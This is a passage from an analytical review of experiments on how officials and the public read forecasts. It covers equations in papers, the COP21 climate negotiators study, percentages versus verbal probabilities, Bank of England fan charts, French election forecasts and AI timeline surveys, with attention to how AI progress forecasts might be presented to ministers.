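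Each additional equation per page went with 22% fewer citations. Counting only equations in the main text, the drop was 28%, and 35% for citations from non-theoretical papers. The drop compounds, so two extra main-text equations per page would go with 48% fewer total citations (0.72² = 0.52). Among papers under ten pages, those with up to one equation every two pages were cited by non-theoretical papers as often as those with none, but those with more than one per page were cited less than half as often.

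Equations in appendices had no detectable effect on total citations, but this is weak evidence for moving them there, because appendix equations were uncommon and the margin of error is wide. The 95% interval runs from a 35% drop to a 52% rise, so it includes the 28% drop for equations in the main text.

The headline drop of 28% may also be too high for a typical paper. Fawcett and Higginson let the effect of equations vary with a paper's length. In such a model, the headline figure describes a paper of zero pages unless the analyst measures length from the average. Their published coefficients suggest that they used raw page counts, because the model starts from 29 citations although the average paper had 45. If so, the drop for an eight-page paper is closer to 16% (0.72 × 1.02^8 = 0.84), though the adjustment for length is uncertain.

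Other researchers objected in letters to the same journal. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reran the analysis and let the effect of equations differ between journals. His model fitted the data better, and in The American Naturalist, the most theoretical of the three, citations rose with equation density. He also pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory. Papers with many equations tend to be theoretical, so citation counts can't separate a dislike of equations from a lack of interest in theory.

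In their original paper, Fawcett and Higginson repeated the analysis with only the 247 papers that contained at least one equation, and the drop for equations in the main text was still 28%. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from comparing theory with fieldwork, but a paper with four equations per page may still be more theoretical than one with a single equation.

Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, replotted the biology data and found that the trend disappeared when they counted all citations and ignored paper length. The two most-cited papers in the sample had 1.9 and 2.7 equations per page. They also took 1,000 articles from each of two volumes of Physical Review Letters and found no significant effect, because any decline was well within their error bars.

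Those error bars showed the spread among individual papers, which is much larger than the uncertainty in a group's average. The average of 100 papers is ten times as precise as a single paper's count. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, ran a formal test on the physics data and found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, maintained that the data were too noisy to show a trend.

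Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger statistical argument, since noisy data can still contain a small average effect. But they accept that equation density explains only a small part of the variation in citations between papers. A correlation of 6% in physics is also much weaker evidence of lost readers than the original biology figures seemed to be.

### What a citation measures

Even if equations reduce citations, they may not reduce understanding. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, note that a citation in a long list, added to show awareness of a field, is worth far less than a citation to a paper that someone has built on. Citation counts weight both equally. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, gives the example of a paper on BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences. The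 paper had 32,000 citations, yet biologists routinely confuse the tool's main measure with a different statistic.

Citations also record only what people do when they write papers. They don't show whether a minister's adviser gives up at the first equation or skips it and understands the rest. Some researchers may even cite a mathematical paper because it looks rigorous, whether or not it is.

This helps to explain how Eriksson's result and the biology result could both be true. Rating an abstract highly takes a minute and commits the reader to nothing, whereas using a paper in one's own research takes work. A legislator could likewise be impressed by an economic model and never open it, in which case the forecast would influence the legislator without being scrutinized.

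Moving the mathematics to a technical annex may keep more people reading, but it could also give the equations more unearned authority. Chitnis and Smith warn that when equations are in an appendix, authors put less effort into explaining them, and reviewers and readers are less likely to work through them. Leaving the equations out entirely can also cause problems. Smith and other colleagues had once described a model of malaria immunity only in analogies, and Chitnis and Smith were later unable to turn it into a formal description, so nobody could develop it further. A rule of thumb with no model behind it is hard to develop for the same reason.

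### The deciding assumption in words

Fawcett and Higginson's recommendation was milder than some critics assumed. The full title of their *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) states that communicating theory requires "more explanation, not fewer equations". They want to keep the equations that express a model's assumptions in the main text and put only the intermediate steps in an appendix. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, they would ideally add text explaining the assumptions, but consider moving some equations to an appendix the most pragmatic solution when journals are short of space.

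For a forecast, this means stating the assumption that most affects the result in words beside the formula. Where the sentence appears matters too. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods*, an article about statistical methods in evolutionary biology, notes that most of the methods' assumptions are documented, but are spread across different sections of long technical papers. Someone who only uses the methods can easily miss them. A policymaker reading a model's annex would face the same difficulty with less time and usually less training.

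Neither Eriksson nor Fawcett and Higginson tested this remedy. Fawcett and Higginson counted equations but did not measure how well the surrounding text explained them, so their data can't show whether a well-explained paper would have kept its readers. Eriksson's equation was meaningless, so it could not be explained. A direct test would give some readers a formula alone and others the same formula with its main assumption stated in words. Half of each group would get a version with an absurd assumption, such as one that makes the forecast infinite within a few years. If stating the assumption helps, readers who see it in words should be more likely than the formula-only group to notice the absurdity and trust that version less, but no more likely to stop reading.

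The result isn't obvious in advance. The neuroscience study found that words, like symbols, can impress people, so an explanatory sentence might make a forecast more convincing without helping anyone judge it. The sentence is more likely to help if a reader without mathematics can dispute it. Most ministers would find nothing to question in "we assume superexponential growth", but if told "we assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last", the assumption behind the fastest dates in the *AI 2027* model, they could at least ask why it is 10%.

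## Experiments with climate negotiators and national security officials

Most experiments on formats recruit students and online volunteers. Officials, by contrast, often know the subject already, their governments may have positions on it, and many deal daily with people trying to persuade them. Two research teams have run randomised experiments with several hundred officials, one on forecasts of global warming and the other on the chances that military operations will succeed.

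### Thirty climate models in Paris

The experiment closest to a briefing on AI trends took place at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. In *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) report interviews with 217 people from more than 100 countries, including eight heads of delegation. They describe all 217 as policymakers and more than half as negotiators. Both descriptions may be overstated, because they list 104 negotiators (48%) in a preprint, and their questionnaire let people describe themselves as campaigners, researchers, company representatives or journalists.

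Each interview began with a question about warming by 2100. Participants had to assume that every country would keep the emissions pledges it had made for the conference, then give the probability of each of four outcomes: less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C and more than 4°C. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They thought 2 to 3°C most likely, closely followed by 3 to 4°C. The median probability for less than 2°C was 8%, although the conference's final agreement aimed for "well below 2°C".

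The interviewers then described one possible future in which emissions stay roughly constant after 2030. They showed the warming predicted for it using 30 climate models from the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Each participant saw one of three charts, assigned at random:

- a box covering the middle 90% of the estimates, with a line at the average
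- the same box, with a dot for each model that fell outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model.

Finally, participants gave the four probabilities again, this time taking the emissions path as given.

Of the policymakers, 19% adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it and 18% left all four probabilities unchanged. To measure how far people moved, Bosetti and colleagues treated each set of four probabilities as a point and calculated the straight-line distance between points:

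d = √[(p1 − f1)² + (p2 − f2)² + (p3 − f3)² + (p4 − f4)²]

Here p1 to p4 are a person's probabilities and f1 to f4 are the forecast's. The average distance from the forecast was 0.41 before people saw the chart and 0.32 afterwards. The average distance between a person's first and second answers was 0.21, so second answers were, on average, closer to people's first answers than to the forecast.

Although 61% of participants moved towards the forecast, many people must have moved partly sideways or away from it. Someone who starts 0.41 from the forecast and moves 0.21 straight towards it ends up 0.20 away, not 0.32. If the 19% who copied the forecast started at the average distance, they account for nearly 0.08 of the 0.09 fall in average distance, and everyone else ended almost as far from the forecast, on average, as they began. Some of the movement sideways or away may be noise, since only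 18% of participants gave first answers that added up to 100% and the researchers had to rescale the rest.

In May 2016 the team repeated the main parts of the experiment with students from seven European business schools playing delegates in a two-day simulated negotiation in Rotterdam. (The paper reports 140 students in its main text but 113 in its methods section.) The students had prepared for months and started with beliefs similar to the policymakers', but they ended closer to the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly.

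### A dot for every model

Policymakers who saw all 30 dots were more likely to move their estimates closer to the forecast than those who saw only the box, except for warming above 4°C. The advantage was 12 to 19 percentage points if the preprint's coefficients are changes in probability, as they appear to be. Adding dots only for the outlying models made no difference.

The advantage of the full set of dots is less certain than the finding that officials' answers moved little. It appeared on a measure of whether, for each temperature range, a person's second answer was closer to the forecast than the first. It was not statistically significant on other measures, including overall distance from the forecast.

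The format made no detectable difference to the students. An effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another by chance, so this doesn't establish that policymakers and students respond differently to dots. The preprint compares the two groups directly in four ways, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one.

*Communication*, a commentary on the experiment, recommends the easily applied principle of showing every model, but leaves open why it worked. Greater trust is an unlikely reason, because policymakers rated the three charts about equally credible. Perhaps the dots made the answer easier to work out. If 12 of the 30 dots lie between 2 and 3°C, a delegate can count them and write 40%. A delegate can't do this with a box or a fan chart, which shades bands of probability around a forecast. If counting is the explanation, the dots helped people read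 the forecast but may not have made it more convincing.

### Three explanations for holding on

Bosetti and colleagues suggest that confidence kept policymakers close to their first answers. The policymakers' median confidence was 5 out of 7, and the students' was 4. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones ended further from the forecast. Negotiators moved least of all, but they were no more confident than the others, and their distance from the forecast did not depend on their confidence.

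Negotiators may instead have hesitated, consciously or not, to give probabilities that differed from their country's position. National interest seems to affect how governments read evidence. *The global politics of scientific consensus*, a study of the IPCC, found that large polluters are more likely to agree with each other on how to interpret relatively uncertain science. But the Paris data only partly support this explanation. Among participants from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, negotiators ended further from the forecast than others did. In the vulnerable, emerging or high-emitting countries, people with no negotiating mandate ended just as far from it as negotiators.

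The preprint gives a third explanation, which the published paper omits. People sometimes answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. The interviewers asked how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a particular path, but some policymakers may instead have given the warming they expected, which would reflect their doubts about that path. PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home* says that readers often make the same mistake, confusing uncertainty about future emissions with uncertainty in the climate models. Experts on climate politics might be especially prone to it, because they have opinions about whether governments will keep their promises.

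A negotiator who is protecting a position may speak more freely if an adviser meets them in private, but one who has answered the wrong question needs the adviser to word the question more clearly.

### What a rational delegate should have answered

The policymakers' two estimates answered different questions, so it is hard to say how far the second should have moved from the first. The first question left emissions after 2030 open, while the second told them to assume constant emissions. A delegate might think emissions are equally likely to stay constant or to rise, and put the chance of more than 3°C of warming at 30% if they stay constant and 70% if they rise. Her first answer would be 50%. Told to assume constant emissions, she should answer 30%, even if she learns nothing from the models. A delegate with the same conditional estimates who expected constant emissions all along would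 answer 30% both times. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the new condition from the effect of the forecast.

The forecast may also have contained little new information, since the IPCC had published the model results about two years earlier and some delegates probably knew them. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that a person has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds again. The spread of the models also may not give the right probabilities, since climate models share some assumptions and could all be wrong in the same direction.

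Bosetti and colleagues seem to have softened their view. In the preprint, they call adopting the forecast "the rational thing to do" for anyone who isn't a climate scientist and has no private information about the models. The published paper says that people who knew of controversies over the forecast could reasonably give more weight to their own views. Freeman et al. (2025) likewise distinguish a policymaker who adopts the IPCC's latest range from one who combines it with earlier beliefs. They find that for the first, a narrower range of possible warming weakens the case for cutting emissions, because uncertainty itself is costly.

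The comparison with the students is therefore more informative than the distance from the forecast. Both groups answered the same two questions and started from similar beliefs, but the policymakers revised their answers less. This could reflect stubbornness or expertise. The policymakers were 42 years old on average, compared with 25 for the students, and about a quarter had doctorates. But greater knowledge would normally have affected their first answers too, and those hardly differed from the students'.

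### Percentages instead of "likely"

National security officials often receive forecasts in words such as "likely" or "very likely". In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. Many analysts fear that a number makes a subjective judgement look more scientific than it is, much as a meaningless equation made research look better to Eriksson's participants. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether this fear was justified in a study of 407 officials in two advanced military education programmes.

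About 62% of the officials were American officers at or near the rank of colonel, 13% were foreign officers, and 25% were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. More than 95% of those invited took part, so self-selection is a small concern. The researchers ran the same experiments online with 3,017 Americans.

In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half saw every probability in words and half saw every probability as a percentage. Each proposal had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information.

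The table shows how support changed when percentages replaced words. The second group of officials read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue.

| Participants | Proposal | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| First group of officials (208) | All proposals and versions | −0.10 (not significant) |
| First group of officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| Second group of officials (199) | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 |
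| Online participants (1,458) | All proposals and versions | −0.45 |
| Online participants | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.98 |

Percentages made officials clearly more cautious only in the neutral hostage rescue scenario. Two separate groups showed this effect, so it is unlikely to be chance. Support for waiting also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11 in the second group and by less in the first. Percentages did not make officials keener to act, as the fear of false rigour would predict.

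The arithmetic of the hostage rescue may explain why it stands out. In words, the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive, which sounds promising. In percentages, the chances were 65% and 80%, which multiply to 52%, little better than a coin toss. If the raid failed, the kidnappers were 95% likely to kill the hostages. Words can't be multiplied, so they make it harder to see how quickly the chance of success falls when a plan has several uncertain steps. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether the extra caution reflects better thinking or a dislike of acting on numbers.

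An AI forecast can have the same structure. A minister might hear that AI will "likely" automate coding by 2029, and that this would "very likely" speed up AI research. The chance of both could be 52% or 80%, depending on what the forecaster meant by those words.

In the second experiment, participants gave their own probabilities for statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half used percentages and half chose from seven phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers. They scored each answer with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better.

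Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases because they were overconfident. Their estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. Raising an estimate from 80% to 95% improves the score by 0.04 if the statement is true but worsens it by 0.26 if it is false, so it improves the average score only if more than seven in eight such statements are true. Most of the harm came from the least accurate participants. Friedman and colleagues found no significant difference between percentages and phrases among participants who were more accurate than the median.

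The size of the gap depends on how the researchers converted phrases into numbers, and other conversion methods reduced it to between 6% and 11%. Friedman and colleagues think professional analysts would do better, and they cite evidence that an hour's training can markedly reduce overconfidence. On balance, they favour percentages. Their results suggest that officials can safely read percentages but may need training before they produce them, for example when a civil servant combines several AI forecasts into one probability for a minister.

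Neither experiment involved a trend, a growth rate or a model. The proposals were fictional, nobody was responsible for the consequences, and each official answered alone, whereas real decisions of this kind involve meetings, superiors and rival agencies.

### A chart that officials read backwards

More visible detail doesn't always help officials. In *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (2020) showed two IPCC charts to 110 climate decision-makers from 54 countries, 67 of whom worked in government bodies. They also tested 33 trainee German diplomats. One chart showed health risks from climate change, and larger areas or higher values meant larger effects. The other showed the expected time between extreme heat events in each region, so a shorter bar meant more frequent heat.

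Among the decision-makers, 76% correctly answered a question about the first chart, but only 41% correctly answered one about the second, where guessing would have given 25%. The most common mistake was to pick northern Europe because it had the highest values, though it was the least affected of the four regions offered. Only about half of those who said they were completely certain were right. Beliefs about climate change barely changed after people saw the charts.

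The two charts also differed in subject and complexity, so the reversed scale may not be the only cause. Only 11% of the invited decision-makers completed the survey, and Fischer and colleagues suspect that those who declined would have done worse.

Doubling times have the same reversed scale, and people can get them backwards even when they are stated in words. On a bar chart of METR's estimates for different periods, the period with the fastest growth would have the shortest bar, and some officials would probably conclude that AI progress was slowing.

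### When students can stand in for officials

Only the Paris study found that officials and students responded differently. The trainee diplomats read the climate charts about as well as the established decision-makers. The national security officials made better probability estimates than the online participants, but the two groups reacted to percentages in broadly similar ways.

The likely reason is that the tasks were different. People can read a chart or react to a fictional rescue mission without giving up an established view. In Paris, researchers asked people to change their minds about a subject many of them worked on, some as government representatives. Results from students should therefore be a better guide to how policymakers handle arithmetic than to whether they can be persuaded. Schonger and Sele's finding that students handled doubling times better than growth rates may well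 hold for legislators, because the calculation is the same.

Officials may currently be easier to persuade about AI than about climate change. Many of the American local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues felt underinformed about AI, which suggests that they don't yet have firm beliefs about it. If confidence or a public position makes people less willing to change their beliefs, forecasters have more influence before governments commit themselves than afterwards.

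### Showing forecasts without equations

The dots in Paris showed the climate models' predictions. On the measure where format mattered, the chart with dots was more effective than the simplest chart and the one that added only outliers, which tied. This suggests that officials may gain from seeing how separate forecasts are spread out as well as the range they cover. The result doesn't favour formulas over rules of thumb, because nobody saw an equation or a parameter.

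An AI briefing could copy this by plotting one dot for each forecaster's date. Three dots for the August 2026 medians of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland would show at a glance that their dates for an automated coder spanned more than two years. The dots wouldn't show why the forecasters disagree, so a policymaker who wants to know would still need someone to explain which assumptions differ.

Dots can also mislead if the forecasts look more independent than they are. Those three forecasters work together and use the same model, and many other AI forecasts extend the same METR data. Ten dots based on one set of tasks may cluster closely because they share its faults. A chart for ministers could give forecasts from the same data the same colour, so that readers don't mistake a cluster for agreement between independent sources.

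## Experiments with inflation and election forecasts

Participants in the climate and security experiments never learned whether a forecast came true. Ministers do find out, and forecasters still need them to listen after a wrong forecast. Central banks constantly face this problem because official figures come out soon after their inflation forecasts.

The Bank of England long published its forecasts as fan charts. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and advised it to eliminate them. He said they had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. *Anchors aweigh?*, a working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues that the Bank published in July 2026, offers evidence against this advice. The researchers tested how well people read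 several kinds of chart and how they react when a forecast turns out wrong. The paper is research in progress and doesn't represent the Bank's view.

### Six charts of one forecast

The first part of the study had 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and doctoral students in economics. Each person judged five charts of invented inflation data and could earn a bonus for correct answers. The point forecast was a single line. The fan chart had bands covering 70% and 90% of possible outcomes. The other formats were a 99% range between dotted lines, a box-and-whisker plot, a plot with one dot for each of nine forecasters, and a speedometer pointing to the most likely value. The table gives adjusted estimates for the public.

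| Format | Ease of reading (1 to 7) | Found the likeliest value | Gave the right probability for a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | under 1% |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | under 1% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

Experts also found point forecasts easiest, rating them 6.2 on average, against 5.8 for fan charts. But half of the public thought the point forecast showed little uncertainty. The other half correctly chose "can't tell", since a single line doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Experts were far more likely to answer correctly.

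The last column exaggerates the fan chart's advantage over the point forecast. A single line doesn't show probabilities, so the experts also scored zero with it, although nearly all of them recognised that the chart didn't contain the answer. The fairer comparison is with the box-and-whisker plot and the speedometer, which do show probabilities. The fan chart's lead over them is modest. The speedometer did slightly better than the fan chart on a combined accuracy score, but both groups rated it the hardest to read.

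Readers made a different mistake with dot plots. The dots showed only how much nine forecasters disagreed, and all nine could agree and still be wrong. Many readers took the dots as a sign of low uncertainty, and more than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability that the plot could not support. Some readers would probably make the same mistakes if an AI briefing used the dots from the Paris climate experiment.

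### A forecast, a miss and a revision

In the second part, about 800 members of the public each went through a whole forecasting cycle twice, once with a point forecast and once with a fan chart, which produced 1,600 observations. (The paper's summary gives 1,600 as the number of participants.) They first saw 12 years of invented inflation figures, with a central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years. They then saw the bank's forecast, the actual result for the first year and a revised forecast, and could change their predictions after each. They earned more money for more accurate predictions.

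McMahon and colleagues measured the distance |x − f|, where x is a person's prediction and f is the bank's forecast. The next table shows how many people's predictions for the last of the three years were within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast.

| Stage | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| Before the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After the forecast | 90% |
| After the first year's result | 65% |
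| After the revised forecast | 84% |

The miss wiped out everything the bank had gained from its first forecast, and the revision won back about three-quarters of it.

The size and direction of the miss were random. McMahon and colleagues call a miss "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year. The table below shows how much a fan chart changed people's distance from the bank, in percentage points, compared with a point forecast. A minus sign means that people with fan charts stayed closer to the bank. The right-hand column uses only each person's first run, before anyone had seen both formats. A star marks results significant at the 5% level.

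| When | All runs | First runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | +0.03* | +0.05* |
| After any miss | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| After an unlucky miss | −0.05* | 0.00 |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12* | −0.06 |
| After a large, upward, unlucky miss | −0.25* | −0.15* |

McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy. When the bank publishes a range, people follow its forecast a little less closely, but those who already knew that errors were likely have less reason to abandon the forecast after a bad miss. They conclude that the benefit after a miss is about five times as large as the loss from people following the forecast less closely. The main results give a ratio of eight for the worst kind of miss and the first runs give three, so the exact figure is uncertain.

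None of these ratios shows that the insurance pays for itself, because they compare the cost with the benefit in the worst case only. After all other misses, people with fan charts were about 0.03 points further from the bank than people with point forecasts. Let p be the share of misses that are large, upward and unlucky, and give equal weight to the periods before and after a miss. Fan charts then keep people closer overall only if

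0.253p > 0.031 + 0.029 · (1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 21%. In the experiment itself, the average benefit after a miss was 0.01 points, which didn't cover the initial cost of 0.03. People buy home insurance on similar terms, paying in more than they expect to get back because a fire would ruin them. A forecaster who could lose an audience permanently after one bad miss has the same reason to publish a range.

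This experiment can't show whether audiences actually abandon a forecaster. It measured how close participants stayed to the bank's forecast, which is only a rough stand-in for trust. Participants also had a financial reason to keep using the bank's numbers, whereas a legislator can stop inviting the forecaster. Once participants had seen the revised forecast, there was no reliable difference between the two formats. Staying close was also the right choice in the experiment, because the invented bank's forecasts were the best possible ones and its 90% bands contained 90% of outcomes, which no AI forecaster can promise.

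Fan charts also made people slightly less overconfident. McMahon and colleagues asked people for upper and lower bounds that would "almost certainly" include the true value. Between 65% and 75% of the ranges they gave were narrower than 1.25 points, even though a range that wide held only the middle half of past inflation figures. Fan charts widened the average range for the final year from about 1.0 to 1.1 points. Most of this increase came from the 90% fans, while the 70% fans had no clear effect at first. Some of the overconfidence may come from the payment scheme, which rewarded narrow ranges.

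Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, draws on this work in *Central reservations*. He argues that fan charts got a bad name mainly because some of their forecasts were wrong, and that the format usefully reminds people that point forecasts are fragile. He is less sure about scenarios, which replaced the central forecast in the Bank of England's April 2026 report, because he thinks they can't supply baseline probabilities or anchor expectations. The same objection applies to the four AI scenarios that Bengio and colleagues published without probabilities. The experiment could have helped here, because a seminar abstract, *Anchors Aweigh?* (McMahon, 2025), describes tests of forecasts that depend on stated conditions, but the July paper leaves those tests out.

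### Vote shares and chances

A forecaster has to choose which quantity to report as well as whether to show a range. The same model can produce the expected size of something or the chance that it will pass a threshold, and readers can mistake one for the other.

Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, surveyed 2,934 people in France just before the first round of the 2022 presidential election, which sends two candidates to a run-off. They presented a real forecast by The Economist in three formats: each candidate's projected share of the vote, each candidate's probability of reaching the run-off, and a verbal version such as "very likely". Respondents saw a random selection of these formats, or none. They then estimated the first-round vote shares of Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen and one other candidate, and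 named the two who would advance.

Respondents who saw no forecast expected Macron to get about 40% of the vote on average, but he got about 28%. Those who saw only the projected vote shares gave estimates nearly 5 points lower, and those who saw only the probabilities gave estimates about 4 points higher. The vote shares reduced the average error for Macron by 3.8 points, while the probabilities increased it by 2.9. Respondents who saw both formats did about as well as those who saw no forecast. The pattern was similar but weaker for Le Pen and mostly undetectable for the other candidates. The verbal version made little difference.

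The probabilities were not wrong, but they answered another question. If d is a candidate's expected lead over the third-placed rival and s is the standard deviation of the forecast's error in that lead, the chance of staying ahead is roughly

P = Φ(d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that s is 3 points. A lead of 2 points gives a 75% chance of staying ahead, and a lead of 5 points gives 95%. Three extra points of the vote have added 20 points of probability. Someone who sees "95%" and has to guess a vote share needs to know s to work backwards, and the chart doesn't give it. Many respondents may simply have let a high percentage pull their estimate upwards, though Barnfield and colleagues did not test this explanation.

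The probabilities did help with the question they were meant for when they were shown with the vote shares. Respondents who saw both formats were about 10 percentage points more likely to name the two finalists than those who saw no forecast. Neither format had a clear effect alone.

AI forecasts can cause the same confusion because they use several kinds of percentage. The 80% in an "80% time horizon" is how often a model succeeds at a task. An "80% interval" describes a forecaster's uncertainty, and "an 80% chance by 2028" is the probability of reaching a threshold by that year. A legislator who hears all three in one meeting could easily think the last one means AI will do 80% of the work.

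Probabilities also change much faster than the trend behind them. Suppose AI can now do 16-hour tasks, and a forecaster's median doubling time is five months, with an 80% interval from 3 to 8.3 months. If the doubling time is lognormally distributed, the probability that AI can do month-long tasks (167 hours) is 19% after one year, 56% after 18 months and 81% after two years. A minister who saw the first and last figures might think the forecaster had become far more alarmed, although only the date in the question had changed. The forecaster should give a task length if the minister needs to know how long a task AI will be able to do, and a probability if the decision depends on a deadline.

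### A doubling time stated alone

"It doubles every seven months" is a point forecast of a growth rate. The British results suggest that it spreads easily because people find a single value the easiest to read and follow it slightly more closely. They also suggest that about half of its audience may take it as more certain than the forecaster intended. Both inferences are tentative because, apart from the 75 experts, who only judged charts, the subjects were ordinary British and French adults, and none of them judged a forecast about AI or a doubling time. McMahon and colleagues also did not study whether people repeat a forecast to others.

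A doubling time given without a range is most open to doubt when the forecaster revises it, as AISI did with its estimate for hacking tasks, because readers can't tell whether the new number falls within the original uncertainty.

A range helps only if it is wide enough to include the revision. METR's later estimates of 131 and 89 days are both far below Kwa and colleagues' interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval covered only statistical error in the past trend, so a fan chart drawn from it would have misled readers about how far the estimate could move. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, based largely on judgement, contains all of METR's estimates. Such an interval is harder to defend statistically but would have prepared a minister better for the revisions.

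A rule of thumb can include a range, since "every three to nine months" is almost as short as "every seven months". But nobody in the British study saw a range in words, and McMahon and colleagues suspect that people would learn less about uncertainty from words than from a picture.

### If progress stalls

AI progress could also be slower than forecast. In the Tech Policy Press opinion article *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) warns that a plateau could discredit the people who predicted rapid growth in AI's risks. Progress might stall if investors cut funding because profits don't arrive, or if researchers have to switch to a new technical approach. Leicht expects any plateau to be temporary, but policymakers could still take it as proof that the warnings were false. They could then distrust the policies based on those warnings and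 the people who gave them, even when those people propose something new. Leicht calls this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Meanwhile, industry would press for weaker rules to revive growth.

Leicht's worry is reasonable, although he offers no data on how policymakers react to a plateau, and AI's time horizons have kept growing since he wrote. Vallance's notebook records Boris Johnson dismissing the government's COVID-19 graphs, saying they had been wrong last time, while ministers were considering new restrictions.

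Despite its headline result, the British experiment provides almost no evidence that a range would protect an AI forecaster whose predictions turned out too fast. If a rising trend plateaus, the quantity ends up below the forecast and moves away from its long-run forecast, so the miss would count as unlucky. McMahon and colleagues don't report results for large downward misses separately, but fan charts helped by 0.25 points after large upward unlucky misses and by only 0.12 after all large unlucky ones. If upward and downward misses were about equally common, the benefit after downward ones must have been close to zero. Inflation may be a special case, since households react more to rising prices than to falling ones.

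Saying openly in advance that progress could level off might work better, and Leicht recommends it. He also wants advocates to hedge their predictions and favour policies that make sense whether or not progress continues. His main example is giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the technology themselves.

### Warning before the range settles

Leicht also argues that risks can build up during a plateau. Computing power keeps getting cheaper and more organisations come to rely on AI, so the next advance could spread much faster than the last. He asks readers to imagine that today's language models had arrived when computing power was 100 times as cost-efficient, leaving far less time to assess their risks and legislate. This argument counts against going further than Leicht does and withholding a warning until the estimates agree, because a government that had spent the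 plateau waiting for better forecasts would be poorly prepared.

Delay is also harmful if the trend continues, because time horizons then grow several-fold in a year. The estimates may never settle anyway, since METR's estimates depend on the period fitted and the set of tasks.

An early warning seems to get people's attention even when its range is wide. Before the miss, the 90% fans moved people 0.033 points further from the bank's forecast than a point forecast did, and the 70% fans moved them almost the same amount, 0.030 points. If legislators respond as the British public did, an unsure forecaster can publish a wide range now and narrow it later.

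The width of the range matters to a legislator only if its two ends call for different decisions. A doubling time of four to eight months means growth of between 8 and 64 times over two years, and a law that takes two years to come into force needs a review provision in either case. The decision is harder for a costly measure that would be worthwhile only if growth reached 64 times. Waiting for more evidence could then be sensible, but legislators can weigh that option only if the forecaster has given them the whole range.

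## Experiments on AI forecasts and support for policy

Few experiments have used forecasts about AI. The best-known ones test whether a forecast changes people's support for policies, which can happen even if they don't understand the forecast any better.

### Three dates for job losses

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read a different year for the arrival of "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no date. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, UC Merced, the text said experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would disappear, and rated their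 worry and their support for several policies.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reproduces the abstract of the paper, published in The Journal of Politics. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for job retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that read none, but their policy preferences did not differ. Estimates of when the job losses would come also barely changed.

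The news article is inconsistent about how timelines affected worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 date had a significant effect. The abstract is consistent with the later account, as is ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, which reports that Americans "shrug a bit less" at a date 36 years away.

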